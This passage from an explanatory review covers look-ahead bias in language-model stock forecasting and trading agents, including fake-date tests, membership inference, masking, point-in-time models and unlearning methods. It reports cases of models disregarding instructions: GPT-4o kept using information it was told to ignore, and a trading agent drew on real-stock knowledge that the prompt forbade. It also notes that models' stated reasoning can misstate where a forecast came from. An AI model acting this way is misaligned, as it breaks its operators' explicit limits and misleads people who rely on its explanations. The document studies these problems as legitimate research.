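If the model uses only the supplied figures, as instructed, its forecasts should be the same for both dates. A difference suggests that the real date led the model to use information it was instructed to ignore.

The explanation that comes with a forecast is a poor guide to whether the forecast came from memory. In one reply to the 2005 prompt, Kimi-K2, an open-weight Chinese model, correctly forecast a rate of 5.0% in May 2006. The reply described the forecast as using only information available by May 2002 and based it on the Federal Reserve's rate rises in the 1990s. That reasoning is sensible and could have led to the same number without any memory of the outcome, so the correct answer is also inconclusive.

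Eliseev and Seleznev ran the comparison on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, for three economic variables and 80 dates between 2005 and early 2025. They collected 100 forecasts for each real date and 100 for its fake counterpart, then measured the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions for each pair. They shuffled the real and fake labels 10,000 times to see how often chance would produce a gap that large, and none of the three models passed this test.

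A second version of the test bans only information from after the forecast date, so in the example the model may use anything up to May 2005. This version is meant to detect what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias. For a forecast about 2005, the model's training data includes a great deal about the policy debates and events of the preceding months, which a forecaster at the time also knew. The model lacks this background for dates after its release, so its accuracy on past dates can overstate its future accuracy even if it never uses hindsight. The models failed this version too, but because they had already failed the first, the result cannot separate context bias from look-ahead bias.

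Trading agents have the same problem. In a backtest of 2022, an agent may trade on background that its prompts never mention, such as which companies had recently lost a major customer. In live trading, someone has to give the agent that information.

A model can fail a fake date test for reasons other than look-ahead bias. It may respond to the date itself, for instance because it associates some months with particular price patterns, or it may misread the prompt and treat the forecast date as the limit on its knowledge. Eliseev and Seleznev checked the first possibility by moving the forecast date through the years up to 2035, with the ban set near the models' release. The forecasts changed slightly, but in most cases much less than they did between real and fake dates. This makes look-ahead bias the more likely cause but doesn't prove it.

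A model could also pass the test while using knowledge of later events. It might recognize the figures for 2005 even when the prompt says 2030, and so give the same forecast in both prompts. Because the test doesn't compare forecasts with outcomes, it can show that the real date changes a forecast, but not that the change makes the forecast more accurate.

### Guessing what was in the training data

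Membership inference tries to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. Most methods start with the probabilities the model gives to the words in the text. These are usually higher for word sequences the model was trained on, so an unusually predictable passage may have been in the training data. Min-K%, a popular variant, uses only the least predictable words, such as exact prices and dates, because a model that was not trained on the passage should give them especially low probabilities. The first version of the LAP test, from December 2025, used this approach instead of the date-only question, so its figures are not comparable with those from June 2026.

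Roy and colleagues tested five membership-inference methods in *MemGuard-Alpha*, using their seven small models and 42,800 short prompts about large US stocks. A typical prompt was an unfinished sentence about Apple's closing price on a given day. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen pre-cutoff case as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen post-cutoff case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

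Their combined score reached an AUC of 1.000, but only because one of its components was the distance between the prompt's date and the model's cutoff, and they had used the same cutoff to define which prompts counted as seen. As Roy and colleagues point out, the date-only version of LAP avoids this circularity because it is calculated without the cutoff.

Roy and colleagues then held the date fixed by comparing the seven models on the same prompt. They tested whether the scores could identify which models had the prompt's date in their training period. The best methods appeared to do this almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. But Qwen2.5-7B assigns higher probability to nearly any text than GPT-2 does, and it also has a much later cutoff. A method could therefore reach a high AUC by separating stronger models from weaker ones. When Roy and colleagues adjusted each score for the model's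 usual level, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

One model, TinyLlama, still seemed to support the method, with an AUC of 0.93 when they tested it separately. If memory were responsible, the contrast should remain visible close to the cutoff, where texts on either side differ in little except whether the model could have seen them. Instead, the AUC fell as the window around the cutoff narrowed:

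| Prompts included | AUC for TinyLlama |
|---|---|
| Full sample | 0.93 |
| Within 12 months of the cutoff | 0.79 |
| Within 9 months | 0.72 |
| Within 6 months | 0.43 |
| Within 3 months | 0.38 |

Roy and colleagues attribute the high initial figure to gradual changes in the scores over time. Earlier research supports this explanation. According to Roy and colleagues, Duan and colleagues found that membership inference performs close to chance on the training data of large language models. Das and colleagues beat the best published methods on nine datasets without using the model, relying only on differences between texts that were in the training data and texts that were not.

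Filtering trades by these scores did not reliably help. The models' combined forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.22, and keeping only the less suspect half of the models for each stock and date raised it to 0.37. That improvement was significant under one standard test but not under another. Dropping the weakest model, without using contamination scores, gave 0.38. The first version of the paper reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 for the filter, but its backtest deducted trading costs only from the competing strategies and treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days.

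These results do not rule out that membership inference could work in finance. All seven models were small, so they may have memorized little. Roy and colleagues also wrote the prompt templates themselves, and a model could have learned Apple's closing price from a table without being trained on the sentence in the template.

This last point limits the method even when it works, because an agent's profit depends on whether the model learned the outcome rather than on whether it saw a particular text.

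### Choosing a test for a trading agent

The tests differ in how much access to the model they need and in what they can establish:

| Test | Access needed | What a positive result shows | How memory can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAP regression | Probabilities of the first answer word, plus many past outcomes | Forecasts are more accurate where the model claims to recall the outcome | The recall question misses vague memories, or the sample is too small |
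| Changed inputs | Ability to edit the data and rerun the agent | Decisions depend little on the altered data | The agent combines memory with its inputs, so its answers still change |
| Fake dates | Repeated text answers | The stated date affects the forecast | Later knowledge influences both forecasts equally |
| Membership inference | Probabilities of every word in a text, usually from an open model | The model finds the text unusually predictable | The model learned the outcome from another text |

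Tests that change the inputs or use fake dates work with any model that returns text, so they are the easiest to apply to agents that run on closed models. The LAP test also needs word probabilities, which are available for some closed models. OpenAI, for example, can return the probabilities of the most likely words. If a developer does not provide them, a researcher can ask the recall question many times and count how often each answer appears, but this is less precise.

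LAP gives the most direct evidence that memory affects accuracy, because it is the only one of the four tests that connects recall, forecasts and actual outcomes. For an agent that holds positions for a week, the recall question has to cover the same week. Like any recall probe, LAP would still miss a general tendency to favour stocks that later did well.

The larger obstacle is sample size. If the effect were the same size as in the headline study, a researcher would need about 28,000 headlines to reach a t-statistic of 2. An agent that reviews the 56 stocks in Wang's benchmark once a week makes about 2,900 such judgements a year. A LAP test on a one-year backtest would therefore probably not detect memory, even if it influenced the agent as much as it appears to have influenced the headline ratings.

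## Masking names and dates, and instructing the model to forget

Statistical tests often fail to detect a model's use of memory in a one-year backtest, so many researchers try to prevent it. Some tell the model to ignore everything after the simulated date. Others use masking, which removes names, dates and similar clues from the prompt so that the model cannot identify the stock or period it is trading. Both methods take little effort and can be used with any model.

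### Telling the model to ignore the future

Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter, a threshold that growth has passed about half the time. The prompt told the model to ignore information from after 2010. If the instruction had worked, accuracy should have fallen for later quarters, which the model would have had to forecast. Instead, GPT-4o was 97.6% accurate before 2010 and 98.0% accurate afterwards. Its accuracy was 40% for quarters after its real training cutoff of October 2023.

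The 40% accuracy comes from at most six quarters. A model that was still right 98% of the time would almost never get more than half of them wrong, but the sample is too small to show that GPT-4o forecasts worse than a coin toss.

Trading agents ignore such instructions too. In KTD-Fin, Zhu and colleagues' price-only benchmark of Chinese stocks, the prompt instructs any agent that receives market data to use only that data, and one version forbids "real-stock common knowledge". When real names were visible, the model Step-3.5-Flash still bought Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader" and another company on an expected recovery in the semiconductor industry.

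Zhu and colleagues consider a different remark the clearest sign of memory. The model justified a purchase by citing the stock's jump to the daily price limit on 18 October, and they say it could not have learned that date from the price data. The remark is weaker evidence than they suggest, because the agent saw real dates in that condition and one of its tools returned daily prices.

### Masked headlines and the distraction effect

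Glasserman and Lin (2023) ran an early test of masking in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. They used GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, to classify headlines as good or bad for a company's share price. A simulated portfolio bought stocks with good news, shorted those with bad news and held each position for a day, without trading costs.

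They repeated the test after replacing the company's name with "Blahblahblah". They also replaced up to 20 of its products and services, which they looked up in a Google database, so that a word like "iPhone" would not identify Apple. The table gives the average daily return in basis points:

| Headlines | Period | Named | Masked | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from the web, companies of all sizes | Before the cutoff | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
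| | After the cutoff | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, S&P 500 companies | Before the cutoff | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| | After the cutoff | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Before the cutoff, GPT-3.5 did better with masked headlines than with named ones, whereas the named ones should have done better if the model had profited from memory. Glasserman and Lin attribute this to a distraction effect, in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the text. They reason that remembering the next day's return can only help, so if names lower the strategy's return overall, the harm from general knowledge must outweigh the benefit of that memory.

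One of their examples is a headline about Pfizer's agreement to buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 called the deal bad for Allergan's shares when it could see the company's name, but good when the name was masked. The shares rose 6% in the next trading period. Six months later the deal collapsed and they fell 15%. GPT-3.5 may have learned of the collapse in training and used that hindsight when it saw the name. If so, the hindsight was harmful only because the portfolio sold after one day. An agent that shorted Allergan and held the position for six months might have profited from it. The better results from masked headlines therefore don't show that hindsight is harmless in a backtest with longer holding periods.

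Glasserman and Lin also find a kind of overconfidence. On Thomson Reuters headlines from before the training cutoff, GPT-3.5 lost an average of 138 basis points when it took a wrong view with the company name shown but stayed neutral with the name hidden. It lost an average of 91 basis points when it took a wrong view with the name hidden but stayed neutral with it shown.

The full breakdown suggests that names mostly added noise. On about 10% of those headlines, GPT-3.5 made a prediction only when it could see the name. It was right 51% of the time, and its average gain of 141 basis points was close to its average loss. If it had remembered the outcomes, it should have been right much more often. These extra trades earned almost nothing, and in an equally weighted portfolio they would dilute the returns from the better ones.

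The breakdown for the web headlines is hard to believe. Before the cutoff, when only the masked version produced a prediction, it was wrong 94% of the time. That is far worse than guessing and doesn't fit the masked portfolio's higher return, so the Thomson Reuters results are the better evidence.

GPT-3.5's results may not carry over to newer models. Gao and colleagues, for example, found signs that Llama 3.3 70B rated headlines more accurately where its recall was stronger.

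### Recognizing a masked company

Replacing one company's name can leave obvious clues to its identity. One masked headline in Glasserman and Lin's examples still mentions *Halo Infinite*, a well-known Microsoft game. Another, about merger talks between the chipmakers AMD and Xilinx, hides only the company that the model has to judge, so the other name reveals it.

Entity neutering, proposed by Engelberg and co-authors, is more thorough. A language model replaces identifying information in the text (names, places, dates, products and numbers) with placeholders. According to Lopez-Lira and colleagues, Engelberg and co-authors found that the neutered text had similar sentiment to the original and predicted returns about as well. This could mean that the original predictions relied little on memory, or that the model still recognized the companies.

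Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested whether a model could identify a company from anonymized text. They anonymized the transcript of an earnings call by Ethan Allen, a US furniture company, and asked GPT-4o which company and period it came from. The model correctly identified Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018. The remaining text, which they describe as generic business language, still contained clues. It mentioned wholesale and retail divisions, "design centers" and a benefit from a change in tax law, which fits the US tax cuts passed in December 2017. A well-informed analyst could probably have narrowed down the company and period too.

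Large technology companies were even easier to recognize. GPT-4o identified the company in 100% of the masked calls from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in more than 85% of those from each of Amazon, Alphabet, Nvidia and Tesla. It also gave the right quarter and year for 93.2% of Apple's calls. Masking may therefore be least effective for the stocks that appear most often in trading benchmarks.

A model that can name a masked company when asked may not try to identify it when asked to rate its earnings call, and identifying it may not change the rating. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they argue that successful recognition proves the masked task is not future-invariant, meaning that later knowledge could change the answer.

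A masked test can still have look-ahead bias even if the model doesn't recognize the company. As they point out, the model may still draw on what it knows about the industry or the economy. For instance, a text about cancelled cruises suggests 2020 without identifying any one company.

### What else masking removes

Thorough masking also hides information that an investor could legitimately have used. In the neutered Ethan Allen call, a placeholder replaces the percentage by which earnings per share rose, so the model cannot tell whether the increase was 2% or 40%. Hiding a company's name also hides its size, its competitors and its reputation at the time.

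Glasserman and Lin found weak evidence that names carry useful information about smaller companies. After the cutoff, short positions based on the web headlines earned 23.0 basis points a day with names and 10.0 without them (p = 0.075). They suggest that GPT-3.5 may have learned which stocks react weakly to bad news, for example because the shares are hard to borrow and short.

A poor result in a masked test is difficult to interpret because the model may lack skill, or the masking may have removed something it needed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues accept a masked test only if later knowledge would not change the answer and the model shows statistically detectable skill. Even then, the test may show only that the model can analyze anonymous companies, which is a different task from the one an investor would give it.

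### Separating memory from lost information

The difference between an agent's named and masked returns combines the effects of memory with those of legitimate information. Repeating the comparison after the training cutoff helps to separate them, because the model cannot remember those outcomes. Suppose an invented agent has the following returns:

| | Named | Masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
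| Before the cutoff | 24% | 14% | 10 points |
| After the cutoff | 8% | 7% | 1 point |

The estimated effect of memory is

$$(24 - 14) - (8 - 7) = 9 \text{ points}$$

The named return fell by 16 points, but the masked return also fell by 7, so the calculation attributes only the other 9 points to memory.

The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Masking removes the memory. If the model still recognizes some of the stocks or dates, the masked return of 14% also contains hindsight, and 9 points is probably too low.
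- Apart from memory, names are worth the same in both periods. If they carried legitimate information worth 4 points before the cutoff and 1 point after it, only 6 points would be left for memory.
- Names do not change the agent's exposure to the market. Suppose they raise its beta by 0.2, and the market rises 25% before the cutoff and 5% after it. The extra exposure would then add 5 points in the first period and 1 in the second, which accounts for 4 of the 9 points. Comparing alphas instead of returns would largely remove this problem.
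- The stated cutoff is correct, so the later period really contains nothing that the model remembers.

The estimate is also subject to random variation because it combines four uncertain averages. If each average has an independent standard error of 3 points, the estimate has a standard error of 6 points, and an estimate of 9 points would not be statistically significant.

The method can be fragile, as Glasserman and Lin's results show. Applied to their daily returns, it gives a memory effect of +3.1 basis points for the Thomson Reuters headlines and −11.1 for the web headlines. Their test statistics imply standard errors of about 3.6 and 5.4 if the two periods are independent. The first estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The second is barely significant and has the wrong sign, since remembering the next day's returns should not lower profits. The part of the names' effect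 that is unrelated to memory probably differed between the two periods.

### BlindTrade: masked stocks, visible dates

*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes BlindTrade, a system that trades S&P 500 stocks identified by aliases such as "STOCK_0026". Four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash rate each stock on its momentum, its news, whether its price has moved too far, and its exposure to market risk. Jeon and Lee trained two smaller models on these ratings and on market data to turn the ratings into a portfolio of 20 stocks.

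From January to 1 August 2025, BlindTrade returned 32.2% with a Sharpe ratio of 1.40, compared with 8.5% and 0.64 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In a longer test that started in January 2024, with the smaller models trained only on earlier years, BlindTrade's Sharpe ratio was 0.69, below the fund's 1.06.

Jeon and Lee acknowledge that they did not run a version with real names, so it is unclear what masking changed. They shuffled the system's scores among the stocks, which eliminated the scores' predictive power, and they take this as evidence that the original signal was legitimate. But scores based on memory would also lose their predictive power if they were assigned to the wrong stocks. The shuffle shows that the scores contained some information about particular stocks, but it does not show where that information came from.

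BlindTrade's prompts also include the trading date and instruct the model to use nothing from after the previous day, so the system relies partly on the kind of instruction that GPT-4o did not follow. Gemini's training data could include how the whole market moved after that date, even if the model could not identify any individual stock.

Memorization is still an unlikely explanation for the good result in 2025, because Gemini 2.5 has a stated cutoff of that January. In 2024, which the model may have partly memorized, BlindTrade returned 5.8%, compared with 23.3% for the S&P 500 fund. Memorization would have had little effect on the 2025 test even with real names, so the test provides little evidence that masking works.

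Memory may also have affected the system indirectly, because the smaller models learned from Gemini's ratings of past years. If hindsight made those ratings unusually accurate, the smaller models may have learned to give them too much weight.

### KTD-Fin: ten masked agents on Chinese stocks

KTD-Fin masks stocks with aliases and calendar dates with day numbers. When an agent requests data through one of its tools, the program translates the alias into the real ticker, retrieves the data and masks the reply. Returns and volatilities still come from the real price history.

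Zhu and colleagues ran ten models under full masking from January 2024 to 10 April 2026. The CSI 300 index returned 36.9%, and five of the models beat it. They then split each agent's return into a market component, a component from nine investment styles such as momentum and volatility, and a remainder from choosing individual stocks. Four of the ten show the range:

| Model | Total | Stock selection | Styles | Market |
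|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +70.3 | −0.7 | +29.2 | +41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +51.8 | +0.2 | +16.6 | +35.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | +36.9 | −14.9 | +11.8 | +40.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −23.7 | −77.8 | +22.0 | +32.1 |

The figures are percentage points, averaged over several runs, and the totals differ from the returns on the main leaderboard (85.3% for Qwen3.6-Plus, for example). Only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive stock-selection component, and it was close to zero. Zhu and colleagues don't report the same split for runs with real names, so we can't tell from these results whether names would have improved the agents' choice of stocks.

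They did compare named and masked returns for three of these models over ten shorter periods of about 43 trading days:

| Model | Median return, named | Median return, masked | Yearly turnover, named | Yearly turnover, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15% | −1.43% | 26.7 | 29.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97% | −4.07% | 31.3 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40% | −1.44% | 21.4 | 73.5 |

All three models did better with names, by 1.0 to 1.3 points. Trading costs could explain most of the difference for Claude, which traded more when names were masked. Each unit of turnover (the sum of all changes in portfolio weights) costs about 0.1% on average, so the extra turnover would cost about 0.9 points over 43 days. Costs explain almost none of the difference for the other two models. Their difference may come from memory or from legitimate knowledge of the companies. The comparison cannot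 distinguish these because it does not separate periods before and after each model's cutoff.

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether models could see through the masking. They gave ten models 200 masked snapshots of a stock on a particular date and asked them to identify both:

| Task | Best result | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Name the stock | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Include the stock among five guesses | 10.2% | 1.4% |
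| Date the snapshot to within seven trading days | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| Include the stock among five guesses and date the snapshot | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Masking hides the stocks fairly well, but GLM-5.1 still placed the date within seven trading days about eight times as often as expected by chance. The paper concludes from the last row that any remaining leakage is negligible, but the date alone can be valuable. The CSI 300 rose 24.3% between 9 September and 15 November 2024, so an agent that recognized those weeks could have profited by holding almost any broad selection of stocks. Testing on a single snapshot may also understate the risk, because an agent sees the same aliases throughout a run and could gather more clues.

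### Named and masked runs in rta-bench-1

Wang ran rta-bench-1 with real and masked identities, on periods before and after most of the models' cutoffs. In the masked runs, the program replaces tickers with aliases such as S01 and dates with day numbers, and starts every stock's price at 100. In headlines, it replaces company names with the same aliases, hides well-known people and products, removes dates, and rescales per-share dollar amounts by the same factor as the stock's price. If a stock starts at $200 and a headline mentions a price target of $250, the program gives the model a starting price of 100 and a target of 125. The target is still 25% above the starting price, but the model can't use the original price level to identify the stock.

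Wang acknowledges that some clues remain. Each stock's sector is still visible. The prompt's market data also includes the VIX, an index of expected volatility, and the masking Wang describes does not appear to hide it. In March 2020 the index closed above 80, a level it had previously reached only in late 2008, so a model could probably recognize the Covid-19 crash from that figure alone.

The agents had little stock-picking success to attribute to memory. None of the 91 runs, named or masked, had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. Wang also replaced the stock in each trade with random stocks from the same sector on the same day. Against these substitutes, the agents' trades ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 would mean no skill.

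To isolate the effect of names, Wang compared 43 pairs of runs that used the same model, period and random seed. Names raised the return by 1.3 points on average and beta by 0.21, and beta was higher in 38 of the pairs. The agents mostly used the names as a reason to hold more of the market. Averages of the individual pairs show the consequences:

| Period | S&P 500 fund | Average effect of names on return |
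|---|---|---|
| 2020 (14 pairs) | +17.2% | +6.6 points |
| 2022 (14 pairs) | −18.6% | −3.9 points |
| 2026 (15 pairs) | +12.1% | +1.3 points |

Leaving names in improved results when the market rose and worsened them when it fell, as greater market exposure would. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern in Glasserman and Lin's study. Before the training cutoff, its portfolio based on Thomson Reuters headlines had a beta of 0.32 with names and 0.07 without them. After the cutoff, the betas were 0.22 and 0.02. Since the difference persisted after the cutoff, memory of the test period is unlikely to be the main cause.

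The average effect of names across 2020 and 2022 was +1.3 points, the same as in 2026, so the two-by-two method gives a memory effect of about zero. However, the 2026 period is an imperfect control because GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs in early 2026 and may remember its first weeks.

The lack of a clear effect is surprising because some of the models had memorized a good deal about how stocks moved in 2022. Wang gave the models only a stock's name and a 20-day window and asked how the stock had moved. For 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna's answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. They had the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common direction. For windows after the model's training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero. The 2022 correlation was 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.06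 for Llama 3.2 3B.

Wang then asked GPT-5.6 Luna to forecast the next 20 days from market data, with and without names. Adding names lowered its AUC (here, the probability that it ranks a rising stock ahead of a falling one) by 0.047. When it traded the 2022 bear market, it lost an average of 9.7% with names and 3.7% without them. It lost more with names because it held more stock, whereas an agent that used its memory of that year would have held less.

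GPT-5.6 Luna's alphas are weak evidence in the other direction. With names, its average yearly alpha was 6.7 points higher in 2020 and 2.8 points higher in 2022, but nearly 3 points lower in 2026. Memory could produce this pattern by improving the choice or timing of trades, even while greater market exposure increased the loss in 2022. But each period had only six pairs, all trading the same market, and a single run's alpha typically has a standard error of about 7 points. Llama 3.2 3B, which recalled almost nothing, showed the opposite pattern.

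Wang cautions that a model that does not use its memory in this task may do so in another. The Gemini agent in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* may be an example, since its pre-cutoff profits depended on seeing the companies' names.

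## Models trained only on earlier text, and suppressing recall in existing models

Masking is meant to keep the prompt from triggering a model's memory of later events, but it leaves that memory in the weights. Developers train a point-in-time model only on text written before a stated date, so it should have no memory of later events. Training one is expensive, so other researchers try to suppress an existing model's memory while it produces its answer.

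### Building a point-in-time model

In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built 26 versions of a small model called ChronoBERT, one for each year from 1999 to 2024. They trained the first version on 7 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, news and scientific papers from before 2000. That is very little text for a language model, so they repeated it about 70 times. They made each later version by training a copy of the previous one on the next year's text, adding 65 billion tokens in total by 2024.

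In a backtest, each yearly version of the model is used only for the year after its training text ends. The 2014 version reads the news of 2015, and the 2015 version replaces it in January 2016. By December the model is almost a year out of date, which may reduce its accuracy somewhat, but its training data includes no text from the year being tested.

ChronoBERT has 149 million parameters and produces embeddings, while its companion ChronoGPT can write text. ChronoGPT had 124 million parameters in the March 2025 draft, and by July He and colleagues had enlarged it to 1.5 billion.

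Other model families differ mainly in size and period. Sarkar's StoriesLM, an earlier attempt, was trained only on old news articles, and its last version has 110 million parameters and a 1963 cutoff. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve 1.3-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 100 billion tokens, with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on up to 1 trillion tokens.

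### Checking for later text

He et al. tested for leaks by having each version of ChronoBERT fill in the missing name in a sentence about who became US president after a given election. No version named a president who was first elected after its cutoff. The 2020 version named Trump for the 2024 election, but he was already a well-known president by that version's cutoff.

This test could detect only a large leak, because the models often failed to name presidents who took office before the training text ended. Of the 24 versions trained on text from after George W. Bush took office in January 2001, only 16 named him as the winner of the 2000 election. The test would probably miss a few misdated articles about a company's earnings.

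Yan and colleagues use perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If a model was trained on no text from after its cutoff, its perplexity should be higher for text about later events. This test can cover many more topics than a handful of elections. Kelly and colleagues have released their whole pipeline, including the code that builds the dataset, so others can check how it dates each text.

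### Forecasting returns without later knowledge

He and colleagues compared the models on news from January 2008 to July 2023. Each day, they converted each company's headlines into an embedding and used a regression fitted to earlier months to forecast the company's return the next day. They then formed a portfolio that was long the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and short the tenth with the lowest.

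| Model | Parameters | Training text ends | Return per year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | December 2023 | 65.9% | 4.90 |
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | Year before each test date | 61.0% | 4.80 |
| ChronoGPT (March version) | 124 million | Year before each test date | 57.2% | 4.48 |
| BERT | 110 million | October 2018 | 55.9% | 4.18 |
| FinBERT | 110 million | December 2019 | 53.5% | 3.86 |
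| StoriesLM | 110 million | December 1963 | 47.5% | 3.42 |

ChronoBERT's Sharpe ratio nearly matched that of Llama 3.1, a model more than 50 times its size whose training text covers the whole test period. He et al. conclude that look-ahead bias is modest in this task. The difference between the two Sharpe ratios is not statistically significant, but the reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.2, so the data are also compatible with an advantage of up to about 0.5 for Llama.

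Comparing versions of ChronoBERT supports the conclusion better, because the versions share the same design and size. He et al. ran the test over the whole period with each version, and all of them performed similarly. Yet the 2024 version had trained on text from every year of the test, while the 1999 version had trained on text from none of those years.

The StoriesLM result suggests why this finding may not apply to trading agents. StoriesLM was trained on no text from after 1963, yet it reached 70% of Llama's Sharpe ratio. Its training text contained nothing about how modern companies had fared, so most of the strategy's success must have come from the regression, which learned from recent data what kinds of headlines precede gains. A trading agent usually has no such regression and relies on the model's own judgement.

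Kelly and colleagues also used embeddings. Portfolios based on their point-in-time models had positive Sharpe ratios, close to those of portfolios based on models trained on text from the full period, and larger point-in-time models did better. For agents, the main evidence is still Benhenda's benchmark, in which point-in-time models kept their excess returns across both half-years.

### The costs of a date limit

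Training only on text from before a cutoff date leaves a model less to learn from, especially when the cutoff is early. In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy (2025) note that current models train on trillions of tokens, many of them collected recently. There may not be enough older text to train a model of the same quality with an early cutoff, whatever the budget.

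Kelly and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that earlier point-in-time models were weak largely because they were small, and that their own models approach the performance of strong open models with no date limit on their training data. Their models still lag on some tasks that require a lot of reasoning. This probably matters more for a trading agent, which has to weigh conflicting evidence, than for a model that only produces embeddings.

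The limit also depends on accurate dates. A web page published in 2012 may contain a correction from 2014 or a list of headlines from 2019, and a filter based on publication date would let them in. The date an archive saved the page is safer, because the saved copy cannot contain anything later. But model versions with early cutoffs would then lose old pages that were first archived years after publication. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) also lists heavy curation, and the need to retrain for each cutoff, as drawbacks of this approach.

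Hindsight could even enter through the choice of training text. He et al. kept only texts that a classifier from 2024 rated highly for educational quality. The classifier might favour a 1999 article whose argument later became standard, although the effect on stock forecasts is probably small.

A trading agent also needs a model that follows instructions, and the examples used to teach this can contain information from after the date limit. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) applies the limit to these examples too. It proposes measuring look-ahead bias by comparing the resulting models with ordinary ones of similar size, such as Llama 3.2 3B. Suppose the ordinary model earns 12% in a backtest and the date-limited model earns 7%. The 7% contains no hindsight, but the 5-point gap would probably overstate the bias because it would include any benefit the ordinary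 model gets from more and better training text.

For an investor, the main limitation is that the backtest evaluates only the point-in-time model. A good result for a model with 1.5 billion parameters is weak evidence about an agent running on GPT-5.5. The result is most useful to a fund that will trade with a later version of the same point-in-time model.

### Unlearning with two small models

Unlearning tries to make an existing model behave as if it had never trained on certain text. One simple method trains the model in reverse, so that the text becomes less probable. Li, Wang and Ma object that unlearning methods need a list of what to forget and can damage related knowledge. They also consider unlearning impractical for a large set of backtests, because each model would need a separate round for every stock and date.

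Merchant and Levy's method, Divergence Decoding, leaves the large model's weights alone and changes its output. Before a model picks the next word, it gives each candidate a raw score called a logit, and a function called softmax converts the logits to probabilities. Merchant and Levy fine-tune one small model on text to be forgotten and another on text to be retained, then correct the large model's logits by the difference:

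$$\hat{\ell} = \ell_{\text{large}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{retain}} - \ell_{\text{forget}})$$

A word becomes less likely if the "forget" model gives it a higher score than the "retain" model does, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Another version prevents the large model from using the words with the largest score differences.

The method was tested on Google's Gemma 3 27B, using two 4-billion-parameter models for the correction. The test divided 41 large mergers, which the 27B model remembered and the 4B model mostly did not, into two sets. The method was used to suppress recall of one set while preserving recall of the other. The prompt set the date at the end of the year before the deal and asked which companies the buyer might consider acquiring. The correction significantly reduced how often Gemma named the real target. Gemma's score on a general knowledge test fell from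 77.9% to 77.6%, or to 75.1% when the method barred words outright.

The experiment is easier than a backtest because the "forget" model had trained on questions about these same mergers. A backtest would require training it on text about every relevant event after the simulated date, and the large model could still recall any event the text left out. It is also unclear how far the rate should fall, because some targets were reasonable guesses at the time and a model without hindsight would still have named a few.

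A second experiment changed which airline stocks Gemma recommended. It aimed to make the model forget reports on Southwest and United from 2014–2016 and retain those from 2022–2024. This removed outdated opinions, whereas a backtest needs the model to forget later information. Neither experiment measured trading returns.

Running the method with two 4-billion-parameter models adds only about 30% to the computation for a 27-billion-parameter one. But Roy and colleagues point out that it needs a new pair of small models for each subject and cutoff date. Moving the cutoff forward every month from 2010 to 2020 would take 132 pairs. The small models must also format their answers like the large one, or the correction may reflect differences in layout.

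### FINCAD: subtracting the model's own recall

FINCAD, which Li, Wang and Ma proposed in May 2026, needs no extra models. It runs the same model on two prompts and subtracts one set of logits from the other. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Find a prompt that draws out memory.** An optimizer tries different instructions on up to 200 examples from 2005–2015. Each example gives a stock and a date, and the model must recall whether the price rose or fell over the next 63 trading days. The instruction with the most correct answers wins. For three of the five models in the main test, this was the starting instruction, which simply told the model to recall what it knew from training and predict the outcome.
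2. **Write two prompts for each trade.** The first is the normal trading prompt with the market data. The second has the same stock, date and task but replaces the data with the memory instruction.
3. **Set the strength.** A short test of the model's confidence about that stock and date determines how much to subtract.
4. **Combine the logits.** The model chooses each word of its answer from

$$\text{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{data}} - \alpha\,\ell_{\text{memory}}\big)$$

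where $\ell_{\text{data}}$ comes from the trading prompt and $\ell_{\text{memory}}$ from the memory prompt.

An invented example shows how sensitive the result is to the second prompt. Suppose a model chooses between "buy" and "sell". The data lower the logit of "buy" by 0.5 relative to "sell", and memory raises it by 1.5, so the model buys with a probability of 73%. Without memory, the probability would be 38%. FINCAD would change it as follows:

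| Strength α | Memory prompt draws out memory as strongly as the trading prompt | Memory prompt draws it out twice as strongly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 27% |
| 3 | 38% | Under 1% |

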